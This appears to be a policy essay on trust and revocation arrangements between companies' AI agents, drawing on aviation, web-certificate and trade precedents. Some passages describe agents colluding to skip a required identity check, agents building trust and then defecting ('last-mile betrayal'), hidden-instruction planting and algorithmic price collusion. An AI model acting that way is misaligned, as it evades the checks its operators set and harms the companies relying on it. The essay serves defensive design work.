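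A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered changes to the pilots' procedures, and EASA endorsed the order the same day. Relying on the FAA let EASA act quickly, but the remedy it endorsed proved inadequate. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

China grounded the aircraft the next day, while the FAA told other authorities that it was reviewing changes to MCAS. EASA followed China on 12 March. Britain and Australia also acted before the FAA, breaking with a convention of following its lead, as Fortune (2019) reported. Canada grounded the MAX on 13 March, based on satellite data that *Canada Grounds Boeing 737 Max as FAA Loses One of Last Allies* (Wingrove, 2019) described as "new but inconclusive". The United States grounded it later that day. In its statement, reproduced in Wings' *Transport authorities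 ground 737 MAX* (2019), the FAA cited new evidence from the crash site and refined satellite data.

None of these authorities needed the FAA's consent, because each controls its own airspace. EASA's order even covered foreign airlines flying into or out of the EU.

The European grounding of the MAX lasted more than 22 months. EASA flew its own tests, audited Boeing and the maker of the flight control computer, and extended its review from MCAS to the whole flight control system. It found that damage to one bundle of wires could move the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch, which the original certification should have ruled out. Boeing had also not suitably tested some high-precision approaches with failed sensors. EASA tried them in a simulator and banned the MAX from flying them because the results did not fully meet its requirements.

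EASA still worked with the FAA and with the Canadian and Brazilian authorities. For one type of failure, it relied partly on their tests because the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator. The 2011 agreement also stayed in force. EASA's director told the European Parliament that the agreement had gradually reduced the agency's involvement in American projects and that EASA would now be more independent, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

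The two agencies now vary their reliance with the risk. EASA and FAA's *Simplified Validation Process for Low-Risk Products* (2026) sets out a light procedure for simple cases. For the MAX 10, by contrast, EASA asked to verify several of Boeing's improvements itself. It was still reviewing the documents in June 2026, when Shepardson's *US, Europe near approval of Boeing 737 MAX 7, 10 airplanes* reported that the agencies were also preparing an agreement to share data. The FAA certified the aircraft on 20 October (Haynes, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*, 2026).

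The FAA also withdrew part of its own reliance on Boeing. In 2019 it stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for finished MAX aircraft, the last step before delivery. According to FAA (2026), Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks in September 2025. The FAA found about the same production quality whoever issued them, and it returned this authority to Boeing in July 2026. The manufacturer could restore a supplier's approval in the same way, by checking every transaction itself in alternate weeks and comparing its findings with the supplier's.

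### DigiNotar and Entrust

Web certificates are the closest precedent for agents, because software decides in a fraction of a second whether to accept a certificate. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. The browser accepts it if the chain of signatures leads back to a "root" certificate in a built-in list called the root store. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the main root stores. Any authority in them can vouch for almost any website, so a bad one endangers sites that have never dealt with it.

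In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue fake certificates, including one that covered all of Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the fakes it found, but it missed the Google certificate and did not tell the browser makers. Somebody then used that certificate to intercept the connections of Gmail users in Iran. The interception was discovered in late August, when one of those users reported a warning from Chrome, which had its own list of the keys that Google's sites should use.

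Browser makers began to withdraw trust in DigiNotar on 29 August, 41 days after it noticed the intrusion. The security firm Fox-IT later counted 531 fake certificates, but DigiNotar's records were incomplete, so nobody could be sure there were no others. Revoking certificates one by one would not have been safe, so the browser makers removed DigiNotar altogether.

Even so, they made an exception at first for certificates that DigiNotar issued under the Dutch state's root, because government websites depended on them. The exception ended within days, after the government lost confidence in the company. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give agencies time to find replacements. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

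Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of certificates. Anyone can read these logs, and a log's operator cannot quietly remove an entry. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack signed timestamps from such logs. A company can therefore watch for certificates in its name that it never asked for. With these logs, Google could have found the fake within a day or so instead of seven weeks. The supplier could likewise use a log of agents' credentials to discover that somebody had issued one in its name, but not to detect a genuine agent misbehaving.

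Chrome acted much more gently against Entrust, an American certificate authority that had not suffered a break-in. In early 2024 Entrust issued more than 26,000 certificates that lacked a required web address, kept issuing them after learning of the error, and resisted revoking them by the five-day deadline because doing so would hurt its customers. Google concluded from this and a series of earlier failures that Entrust did not keep its promises to improve.

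In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, and the cut-off came in November. Certificates issued before then kept working until they expired, up to 13 months later, so Entrust's customers had time to switch. Timestamps from public logs made this approach possible because they prevented Entrust from backdating certificates to evade the cut-off, as another authority, WoSign, had done with an earlier deadline. Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor in 2025.

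The two failures called for different responses because DigiNotar's cast doubt on certificates it had already issued, while Entrust's mainly cast doubt on how it would behave in future. If the supplier files an audit report two months late, the manufacturer could stop sending new drawings but let existing orders finish. If the supplier can't say which drawings have leaked, the manufacturer should stop existing orders too.

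Large issuers are harder to remove because removing them breaks so many websites. Symantec had issued about 30% of valid web certificates in 2015. Google lost confidence in Symantec's checks and proposed phasing out its certificates in March 2017, but did not complete the phase-out until October 2018. In 2020 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, found a fault in its own checks that affected about 3 million certificates. It revoked 1.7 million by the deadline for revoking them and left more than a million in place to avoid breaking websites.

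A certificate authority that knows browsers can't remove it without serious disruption has less reason to follow the rules. A supplier that makes a part nobody else can deliver has similar power over the manufacturer. The manufacturer can reduce this power by qualifying a second supplier in advance, even if it buys only a tenth of the parts from that supplier.

### Swiss medical devices

Until May 2021, a recognition agreement let Swiss makers of medical devices sell in the EU on the same terms as EU companies. On 26 May, the EU's new device regulation, which the French implant scandal had helped to shape, took full effect. The agreement still referred to the old rules. As with the Swiss stock exchanges two years earlier, the Commission made an update depend on progress towards a wider treaty with Switzerland. The Swiss government broke off the treaty talks on the day the regulation took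 effect, and recognition lapsed.

Nobody had found Swiss devices unsafe, and Switzerland had already rewritten its own law to match the EU's new rules. Swiss companies still needed a representative in the EU, an importer and new labels. The trade association Swiss Medtech estimated the cost at 114 million francs initially and 75 million a year after that.

Switzerland kept accepting EU certificates because its hospitals depend on imported devices, but it required foreign makers to appoint a Swiss representative. The lapse also harmed safety, because Switzerland's regulator lost its place in the EU's joint surveillance of devices and its access to the shared database. In December 2024 the two sides finished negotiating a package of treaties that would restore recognition. The package still needs approval from the Swiss parliament and probably from voters, and Swiss companies have been without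 recognition for more than five years.

The manufacturer should therefore keep the exchange of warnings separate from the supplier's approval. If the approval ends, the supplier will still have thousands of old drawings on its servers and should still have to report a leak.

| | Trigger | Who decided | Timing | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Two similar crashes | Each aviation authority, for its own airspace | In Europe, 134 days after the first crash and 2 after the second | Boeing and the airlines, with aircraft idle for over 22 months in Europe |
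| DigiNotar | Fake certificates in use | Each browser maker | 41 days after DigiNotar noticed, but about a day after the public report | Iranian users, Dutch agencies, and DigiNotar itself |
| Entrust | Repeated rule-breaking | Google, then other browser makers | Over four months' notice, for new certificates only | Entrust, and customers who had to switch |
| Swiss devices | A political dispute | The European Commission | The day the new rules took effect | Swiss exporters whose devices were still safe |

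In the 737 MAX and DigiNotar cases, authorities and browser makers acted within days once they decided the danger was urgent. Most of the harm came earlier, while someone knew of a problem but did not report it or did not understand how serious it was.

### How many transactions get through?

Agents can do a great deal in the time it takes people to notice a problem. Suppose the supplier's agent makes 120 transactions an hour with the manufacturer's agents, day and night. Most of them are price and stock requests. The number that go through after the supplier's controls fail is

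N = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃),

where r is the number of transactions an hour, t₁ is the time until somebody notices the failure, t₂ is the time until that person tells whoever can withdraw the approval, and t₃ is the time until the withdrawal takes effect.

If the manufacturer learns of the failure first, t₃ can be a few seconds, because its own software can block the agent. The design of the credential matters more when the supplier or the credential's issuer finds out first. If that party can only refuse to renew a 24-hour credential, as many as 2,880 more transactions can go through before it expires, or 1,440 on average if the failure is discovered at a random point in the credential's life. If the manufacturer's software checks every 10 minutes whether the credential is still valid, at most 20 more can go through.

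| | Before anyone notices | After the failure is known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed at once, 24-hour credential | 0 | 2,880 | 2,880 |
| Noticed at once, 10-minute status check | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Unnoticed for a week, 24-hour credential | 20,160 | 2,880 | 23,040 |
| Unnoticed for a week, 10-minute status check | 20,160 | 20 | 20,180 |

Replacing the 24-hour credential with 10-minute status checks removes more than 99% of the exposure if somebody notices the failure at once, but only 12% if it takes a week. In the second case, noticing a day earlier would help about as much. Status checks are cheap, so the manufacturer should have them anyway, but it should spend more of its money on finding failures.

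The table leaves out t₂, the delay in passing on the news. If the supplier stayed silent for 41 days, as DigiNotar did, another 118,080 transactions would go through. The contract could require the supplier to report a suspected leak within an hour and let it confirm the details later. A supplier would hesitate to report if it lost all its business after every false alarm, so an early report should lead only to a short pause.

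Existing designs for agents only partly cover how to withdraw reliance. In the design by Nguyen and Husain, each organisation keeps its own revocation list and can cut off a partner completely. In their tests, this stopped 93% of attacks made through a compromised partner, up from 37%. In all but one of the remaining failures, the models judging the results returned no verdict.

But Nguyen and Husain have not built a way to send revocations from one organisation to the others, so if the manufacturer blocks the supplier, the supplier's other customers may not hear about it. They also did not measure how long recovery takes after somebody steals a key.

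### Files that have left and tasks passed on

A count of transactions gives a price request and a confidential drawing the same weight. The manufacturer can correct a price or cancel an order, at some cost, but it can't get a drawing back. If 1% of the transactions release a drawing, about 200 drawings would get out during a week in which nobody notices the failure.

The manufacturer could hold each drawing for four hours before releasing it, but at this rate that would protect only the five or so drawings in the queue when a failure is discovered. A limit of 10 drawings a day would reduce the week's loss from about 200 drawings to 70. The limit would also slow down honest work, so the manufacturer would have to set it close to what the supplier needs.

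Suppose the supplier's agent asks a subcontractor's agent to quote for hardening the metal, and gives it permission to fetch the drawing from the manufacturer's archive. If the manufacturer revokes the supplier's approval, the subcontractor's permission should end as well. Web certificates work this way because each one depends on the root above it. For agents, the archive would have to check the whole chain of permissions at each request, and no permission could outlast the one it came from.

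Delays add up if each company instead learns of revocations from the one before it. With three links that each update every 10 minutes, a revocation may take 30 minutes to reach the last agent, which could make 60 transactions in that time. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the software checks the model and instructions of the first agent a request reaches, but not those of later agents. They write that a real deployment should repeat the checks at every step.

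Ending the subcontractor's permission stops new requests but does not delete the copies it already has. Reid and colleagues warn that failures between agents can arise beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. The manufacturer has no contract with the subcontractor, so it needs the supplier's contract with the subcontractor to require deletion. The manufacturer also needs a list of everyone who received a file, which is much easier to keep from the start than to reconstruct after a leak.

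### Stopping when nobody knows

Sometimes the status check returns no answer, perhaps because the service is down or an attacker is blocking it. If the manufacturer's software then stops all business, an outage could halt the manufacturer's purchasing, but if the software carries on, it could accept an agent whose approval ended an hour ago.

When browsers checked a certificate's status with the certificate authority and got no reply, they usually accepted the certificate, because otherwise a broken status server would have taken thousands of websites offline. But an attacker who could intercept a connection could often block the status request too, so the check tended to fail when users needed it. Chrome largely stopped making these requests in 2012 and instead receives a list of important revocations from Google. The industry has also shortened the maximum life of certificates, which fell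 to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in 2029.

For agents, the right choice depends on the transaction. Let q be the chance that the approval has ended, given that the status check has failed. Let L be the loss from going ahead if it has ended, and d the cost of waiting. The software should stop if

qL > d.

Suppose q is 0.5%. Delaying a price request costs €2, and answering a bad one costs €50. The expected loss from answering is €0.25, so the software should answer. Delaying a drawing costs €100, and sending it to an agent whose approval has ended costs €200,000. The expected loss from sending it is €1,000, so the software should wait.

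An attacker can raise q by causing the outage, so permission to carry on also needs a time limit. A person should take over after an hour without an answer, by which time 120 transactions will have gone through. The supplier could also fetch a signed statement of its status every few minutes and attach it to each request, as some websites do with their certificates. During a short outage of the status service, the supplier could then keep using its last statement until it expired.

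The aviation authorities faced the same choice in March 2019, when they did not yet know why the second aircraft had crashed. Canada stopped flights on inconclusive data, while the FAA waited for more. Grounding the aircraft for a few days would have done far less harm than a third crash, so the authorities that stopped flights early were right given what they knew, even if the two crashes had turned out to be unrelated.

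Withdrawing reliance halfway through a job has its own dangers. The supplier may already have cut the metal for an order when the manufacturer's software blocks its agent, and a blocked message could be a warning that the parts are faulty. The two companies should therefore agree in advance which messages still get through after a revocation, and name people at each company who can finish or cancel open orders by phone.

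## What would a recognition arrangement for AI agents contain, and would it hold?

The Dutch manufacturer and the Californian supplier could settle most of these questions in one contract before their agents exchange any messages. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes such a "head agreement", which would apply by default whenever the agents of two companies deal with each other. Its terms would include what the agents may do, who bears the risk, when the companies may test and audit, and what triggers revocation.

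A contract can't stop an agent from sending a file, so Reid and colleagues divide a shared framework into two layers: an agreement that binds the organisations, and an infrastructure through which their agents interact. The infrastructure includes software that can block an action.

### Three levels of stakes

The manufacturer needs less evidence for a price request than for a confidential drawing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists features of a task that affect how to delegate it, including how much harm a failure would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how easy the result is to verify. Sending an email outside the company, for example, calls for stricter safeguards than drafting one.

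The two companies could turn these features into three levels. The amounts below are illustrative, and a larger manufacturer would probably set them higher.

| | Routine | Significant | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss before anyone notices | Up to €10,000 | €10,000 to €100,000 | Over €100,000 |
| Examples | Price and stock requests | Orders for parts, drawings of simple brackets | Drawings of unreleased products |
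| Evidence from the supplier | A valid credential | Also a signed report of the agent's configuration, and a yearly audit | Also an auditor's test of the software that sends out files |
| Human approval | None | For orders above €50,000 | For every drawing, with a limit of 10 a day |
| If the supplier's model changes | Continue | Lower the limits until the agent passes new tests | Stop until the agent passes new tests |

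The loss in the first row is the total before somebody notices the problem, because small errors add up. A bad price may cost only €50, but at 120 requests an hour a broken agent could cause losses of €6,000 an hour, or €144,000 a day. Price requests therefore count as routine only if a person or a program checks a sample every hour.

A task moves up one level if nobody can undo it, or if the manufacturer couldn't tell whether the supplier had followed the rule. For example, sharing a drawing of a simple bracket counts as significant. The drawing might be worth €2,000 to a competitor, which would make the task routine, but the manufacturer can't take the drawing back once it is shared.

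### A draft agreement

The main clauses could read as follows:

1. Scope: This agreement covers price requests, orders and drawings that the agents named in Annex A exchange. The agents refuse everything else. The supplier's approval does not extend to its subcontractors.
2. Meanings: A person approves an order by reading and signing it. Passing on a drawing includes sending it to any subcontractor, backup service or language model provider that Annex B does not list. Annex B also settles twelve borderline cases.
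3. Evidence: The supplier provides the evidence that the table requires for each level.
4. Assessors: The manufacturer chooses an accredited auditor from a list that both companies have agreed. The auditor reports what it examined as well as what it found.
5. Changes: The supplier gives ten working days' notice before it changes the agent's model, instructions, tools or file software, or moves any of them to another country. If somebody else makes such a change, the supplier reports it within one working day of finding out.
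6. Joint tests: The companies test their agents together before the agreement starts, after every reported change, and every six months.
7. Incidents: Each company reports a suspected breach within an hour and sends details within three days. This duty lasts for as long as either company holds the other's files.
8. Liability: The supplier pays for losses from a breach, up to €200,000. The limit does not apply if it hid the breach. If the companies' records disagree, a named arbitrator decides.
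9. Suspension: Either company may suspend any level at once if it names a suspected fault. Warnings about faulty parts still get through. The agreement expires after two years, and a company may refuse to renew it only over a stated fault in how the other protects data.

The companies could start with the routine level while an auditor examines the confidentiality rules. This would keep the hardest clause from delaying the rest, as nearly happened with the 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States.

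Some of these clauses have a counterpart in software:

| Subject | What the companies agree | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | A two-hour period in which either company can cancel | Have both agents confirm the terms, then hold the order for two hours |
| Drawings | A ban on passing them on | Send files only to approved recipients |
| Joint tests | A duty to take part | Provide a test environment that resembles real trade |
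| Incidents | A deadline for reports | Keep signed records that both companies can compare |

Reid and colleagues recommend controls of this kind in both layers. They also say the contract should name somebody to settle disputes, because otherwise each company could insist that its own agent had acted correctly, and nobody would put the damage right.

The software has to make these checks because the agents may agree to skip them. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) reports a test in which two agents were supposed to verify each other's identity. In one run, they agreed to skip one of the two checks, against their stated policy, apparently because the language models treated the policy as negotiable. One run can't show how often this happens, but the agents could not have negotiated away a check made by ordinary code.

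*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a stricter design. Both companies sign a contract in a formal language, and each action needs a proof that the contract allows it. A gate run by a third party checks the proof before carrying out the action. The check doesn't depend on the agent's reasons, so the guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious. So far the design covers only one agent under one contract, and it can't correct errors in the contract itself. If the definition of "passing on" left out backup services, the gate would let the agent send every drawing to one.

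### Changes that the supplier doesn't control

The clause on changes may require notice that the supplier can't give. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found that no language model provider's contract guarantees a stable model or promises to announce changes. Every contract lets the provider change or end the service. Anthropic commits to 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but only in its documentation, which it can rewrite at any time. Four of the six providers offer general model names that they redirect to newer models over time, so a supplier that uses such a name can end up on a different model without doing anything.

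The supplier can instead choose a fixed version, which four of the providers offer. The agent's behaviour may still change, since OpenAI states that the infrastructure changes it makes a few times a year can alter the same model's output. A supplier that ran a model on its own servers would control every change, but would also have to pay for the servers and the people to maintain them.

Daily tests are a cheaper safeguard. Suppose the supplier runs the same 50 borderline requests through its agent every morning. If a change makes the agent fail 5% of such requests, the chance that at least one of the 50 fails is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If it fails only 0.1%, the chance is about 5%. The tests would catch a large change within a day or two but could miss a small one for weeks.

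The supplier also needs promises from its model provider about the drawings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a clause that forbids the provider from training its models on customers' data and includes a right to audit compliance. It also recommends updating the file on each provider whenever the model version changes.

### Who pays for a leak?

The supplier probably can't pass its losses on to the company whose model it uses. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) compares the terms of nine providers of AI coding tools and finds that they consistently leave users responsible for correctness and compliance. If similar terms covered the supplier's sales agent, the supplier would have to pay for most leaks.

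A limit on the supplier's liability affects how much the supplier will spend on prevention. Suppose software that controls outgoing files costs €15,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 12% to 2%. A leak would cost the manufacturer €200,000, so the software prevents an average loss of €20,000 a year and is worth buying. If the contract limited the supplier's liability to €100,000, the software would reduce the supplier's average liability by only €10,000 a year. A supplier that cared only about its own costs would buy the software only if the limit were above €150,000.

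A high liability limit doesn't help if the supplier can't pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests a guarantee, money held in escrow, or insurance. Insurance could again weaken the supplier's incentive to control its outgoing files, unless the insurer charges less to suppliers that do.

The manufacturer can't use the contract to avoid its own legal duties. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) explains that companies can divide tasks and liability between them, but they can't change the role each of them has under the Act, which depends on the facts.

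### When two policies meet

The agents also need a rule for when the two companies' policies differ. Microsoft proposes that an agent may use another company's tool only if both companies' policies allow it, so either company can block an action.

This works well for upper limits. Suppose the manufacturer lets its purchasing agent spend up to €60,000 on one order, and the supplier's system accepts orders up to €50,000 without human approval. An order for €45,000 satisfies both policies, so it goes through. An order for €55,000 satisfies only the manufacturer's, so a person at the supplier must approve it. The combined limit is the lower of the two, and the agents can always trade below it.

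Other requirements can together rule out every request. Suppose the supplier's agent asks the manufacturer's archive for a drawing. The manufacturer releases drawings only for processing in the EU. The supplier lets its agent process customers' files only in the United States, where its security staff can monitor them. Each policy allows some requests, but no request can satisfy both. The same conflict arises if one company must delete a file within 30 days and the other must keep it for five years.

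Under Microsoft's proposal, the software refuses such a request and returns a reference number and a code that means the policies conflict, without revealing either company's rules. Staff at the two companies can look up the number in their own logs and work out a solution, such as a server in the Netherlands that the supplier's security staff can monitor.

Under the proposal, a new policy restriction applies from the next request, while a relaxation can wait until the other company's stored copy of the policy expires, normally after five minutes. An out-of-date copy can therefore delay a permitted action but can't allow a forbidden one. Approval covers only the company that was directly accepted, so if the manufacturer accepts the supplier and the supplier accepts a subcontractor, the manufacturer has not accepted the subcontractor.

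This rule applies between companies, and Microsoft's toolkit works differently inside one. Microsoft's draft specification, *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), gives four ways to settle conflicts between rules. A refusal always wins under only one of them, which isn't the default. By default, the rule with the highest priority decides, even if another rule forbids the action. If no rule applies, the engine allows the action unless the operator has changed that setting. The engine refuses the action if it crashes while evaluating a policy, but if it consults outside policy services and they all report errors, it uses the same setting as when no rule applies.

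The proposal for dealings between companies, written three weeks earlier, describes the toolkit as refusing by default. The manufacturer therefore can't assume that a supplier using the toolkit blocks files that no rule mentions, and should ask for these settings as part of the evidence.

The supplier also takes a risk. When the supplier's agent requests a drawing, the manufacturer's software applies both policies, so the supplier relies on the manufacturer to apply the supplier's conditions honestly.

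### Contain, recognise or register

A sceptical manufacturer could avoid such an agreement by containing all counterparties and relying on none of their promises. Nguyen and Husain take roughly this approach: each data owner uses its own code to decide every request. Reid and colleagues recommend it for open environments, where attacks are common. They cite a count of 506 attempts within 72 hours to plant hidden instructions in posts on a single social platform for AI agents.

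Containment is enough when the manufacturer controls what is at stake. Its own software can enforce a spending limit, stop outsiders from changing its archive, and hold back payment until the parts arrive and pass inspection. It can also replace customers' names with placeholders before sending a drawing, so a leak reveals less. But the supplier needs the real dimensions to cut the metal, so containment can't keep the drawing itself secret.

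The best argument for containment is that good behaviour on small matters may not predict behaviour on large ones. An agent can build trust over many interactions and then defect when the most is at stake, which Reid and colleagues call "last-mile betrayal". If the supplier earns €500 on an honest order and could sell one drawing for €100,000, a thousand honest orders for brackets are weak evidence of what it would do with that drawing. A clean record at the routine level should therefore not be enough to move a supplier up to the critical level.

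Recognition is useful where containment isn't possible. Nicolaidis and Shaffer point out that even countries with common rules must either recognise each other's enforcement or repeat it, because no world agency enforces the rules for them. The manufacturer can't repeat the supplier's enforcement inside the supplier's workshop, so it can either accept that enforcement under conditions or keep the drawing and make the part itself.

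Separate agreements become impractical when thousands of operators deal with each other, which is an argument for a common registry or authority. A registry could issue identities, publish revocations and pass on warnings. Reid and colleagues compare this with Let's Encrypt, whose free, automated certificates helped make encryption nearly universal on the web. Nobody provides a comparable service for agents, and no single organisation has the authority and funding to start one. It is also unclear whether anyone who stopped agents across several platforms during an emergency would have legal protection.

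Chains of agents make recognition harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) states that an agent's chain of actions may cross four or five trust boundaries, where one party must decide whether to trust another, and that no single organisation can verify the whole chain. The technical parts exist, but nobody has combined them into a workable specification.

Early registry designs also provide weak evidence. In Microsoft's draft *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a registry gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which overrides any score the agent reports for itself. Third parties can vouch for an agent, but their statements aren't yet signed, and Microsoft advises readers not to treat them as proof.

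Even a perfect registry wouldn't show whether one of the supplier's workshops emails drawings to its machinists. The manufacturer should therefore contain whatever it can and use recognition for the drawings that have to leave. Once a reliable registry exists, the manufacturer can use it for identities and warnings. A central authority that also decided whom to trust would be convenient, but its mistakes would affect every company that relied on it, as DigiNotar's did.

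### How far does the comparison with trade hold?

AI companies release new models far faster than governments negotiate. The FDA took 20 months to extend recognition from eight European inspectorates to all 28, and a supplier might change its agent's model several times in that period. But the FDA recognised the inspectorates rather than each factory or medicine, so a factory could start making a new medicine without a new agreement. The manufacturer could likewise recognise the supplier's procedure for testing new models instead of approving each model.

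That only works if the procedure catches dangerous changes in behaviour, which tests of agents often miss. The companies can rely on it more safely if the most important constraint is in ordinary code, because a short program that controls outgoing files works the same way when the model changes.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its situation, so recognition of product tests is a poor model for agents. A valve that withstands a given pressure in a Californian laboratory will almost certainly withstand it in Rotterdam, but an agent that keeps a drawing confidential in a test may disclose it after a long negotiation.

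Factory inspections are a closer match. Nicolaidis and Shaffer explain that importing countries traditionally regulated the product and left the way it was made to the exporting country. In the 1990s, trade panels found that the United States could not ban tuna imports over fishing methods that killed dolphins. The World Trade Organization later allowed it, subject to conditions, to ban shrimp from boats without devices that protect turtles. A ban on passing on drawings is similar to these fishing rules, because inspecting even a perfect part would not reveal where its drawing went. Trade regulators have dealt with such cases, for example in medicine factories and slaughterhouses, but the work was slow and required repeated visits.

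Many operators build their agents on the same few models, so one fault can affect them all at once. A second supplier is little help if its agent fails whenever the first supplier's does. Reid and colleagues note that the manufacturer won't find out which model a supplier uses unless the agreement requires disclosure. This is one reason for the manufacturer to ask even a trusted supplier for the configuration report.

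When several operators use the same AI model, a fault found by one could serve as a warning to all of them, provided that the one that finds it tells the others. Regulators had a similar warning with the 737 MAX. Airlines around the world flew it, so the first crash alerted every regulator to a possible problem with the same aircraft.

Private companies also lack a regulator's powers. The manufacturer can't fine the supplier, search its offices or force its staff to testify. A contract can replace some of these powers with audit rights and compensation. Unlike a government, the manufacturer can also choose its suppliers, treat them differently from one another and stop buying without proving a risk to an international panel. But its contract doesn't bind a subcontractor that never signed it. If a leaked drawing reaches such a company, the manufacturer has to rely on the courts, for instance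 under trade secret law.

### Lax rules, small companies and competition law

If companies accepted every agent that was legal in its home country, operators would have a reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. The draft agreement avoids this by recognising specific controls at a specific supplier, wherever that supplier is based. A supplier that moved its agent abroad would have to give notice and test the agent again. It also couldn't pick a lenient auditor, because the manufacturer chooses the auditor.

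The two companies could still agree on weak rules that could harm someone else, much as a government may neglect harm to foreign buyers. If the drawings show a machine that belongs to the manufacturer's customer, the companies could save money by dropping a security control while the customer bears most of the risk. The customer is protected only if its own contract covers suppliers or the law requires the control.

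Strict conditions, by contrast, keep out small operators. If a full assessment costs €24,000, that is less than 0.5% of the revenue from a €5 million contract but 48% of the revenue from a €50,000 one. Trust scores can also keep out newcomers. In Microsoft's draft, a newly registered agent starts with 500 points, but the default threshold for trusting another agent is 700, so a new agent with no faults on its record would fail the check.

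The three levels help somewhat, because a small supplier needs only a valid credential to start with routine business. It could also share the cost of an audit with other customers, or view the manufacturer's drawings inside a locked environment if it has only a few such customers. However, Reid and colleagues cite evidence that more capable agents do significantly better in negotiations, so a small company that can't afford a strong model may still get worse prices after it passes every test.

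A scheme run by competing manufacturers could restrict competition, though a contract between one manufacturer and one supplier seldom does. If the manufacturers agreed to refuse every supplier without a certain certificate, they might shut out a cheaper rival to their favourite suppliers. EU guidelines are more favourable to voluntary common standards that anyone can help write and obtain on fair terms. The manufacturers could therefore publish their criteria, share warnings about leaks, and let each company decide for itself whom to deal with.

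The agents could also raise prices together without anyone telling them to. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing software. The software had no way to communicate explicitly, and it wasn't built on language models. Because the companies profit from such behaviour, they have little reason to look for it themselves.

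Reid and colleagues suggest requiring participants to share data about their agents with the framework, so that it can look for suspicious patterns across the whole market. If rival suppliers could read each other's offers in that data, the monitoring would make collusion easier. An independent monitor should therefore receive the data, and competitors should see only the monitor's warnings.
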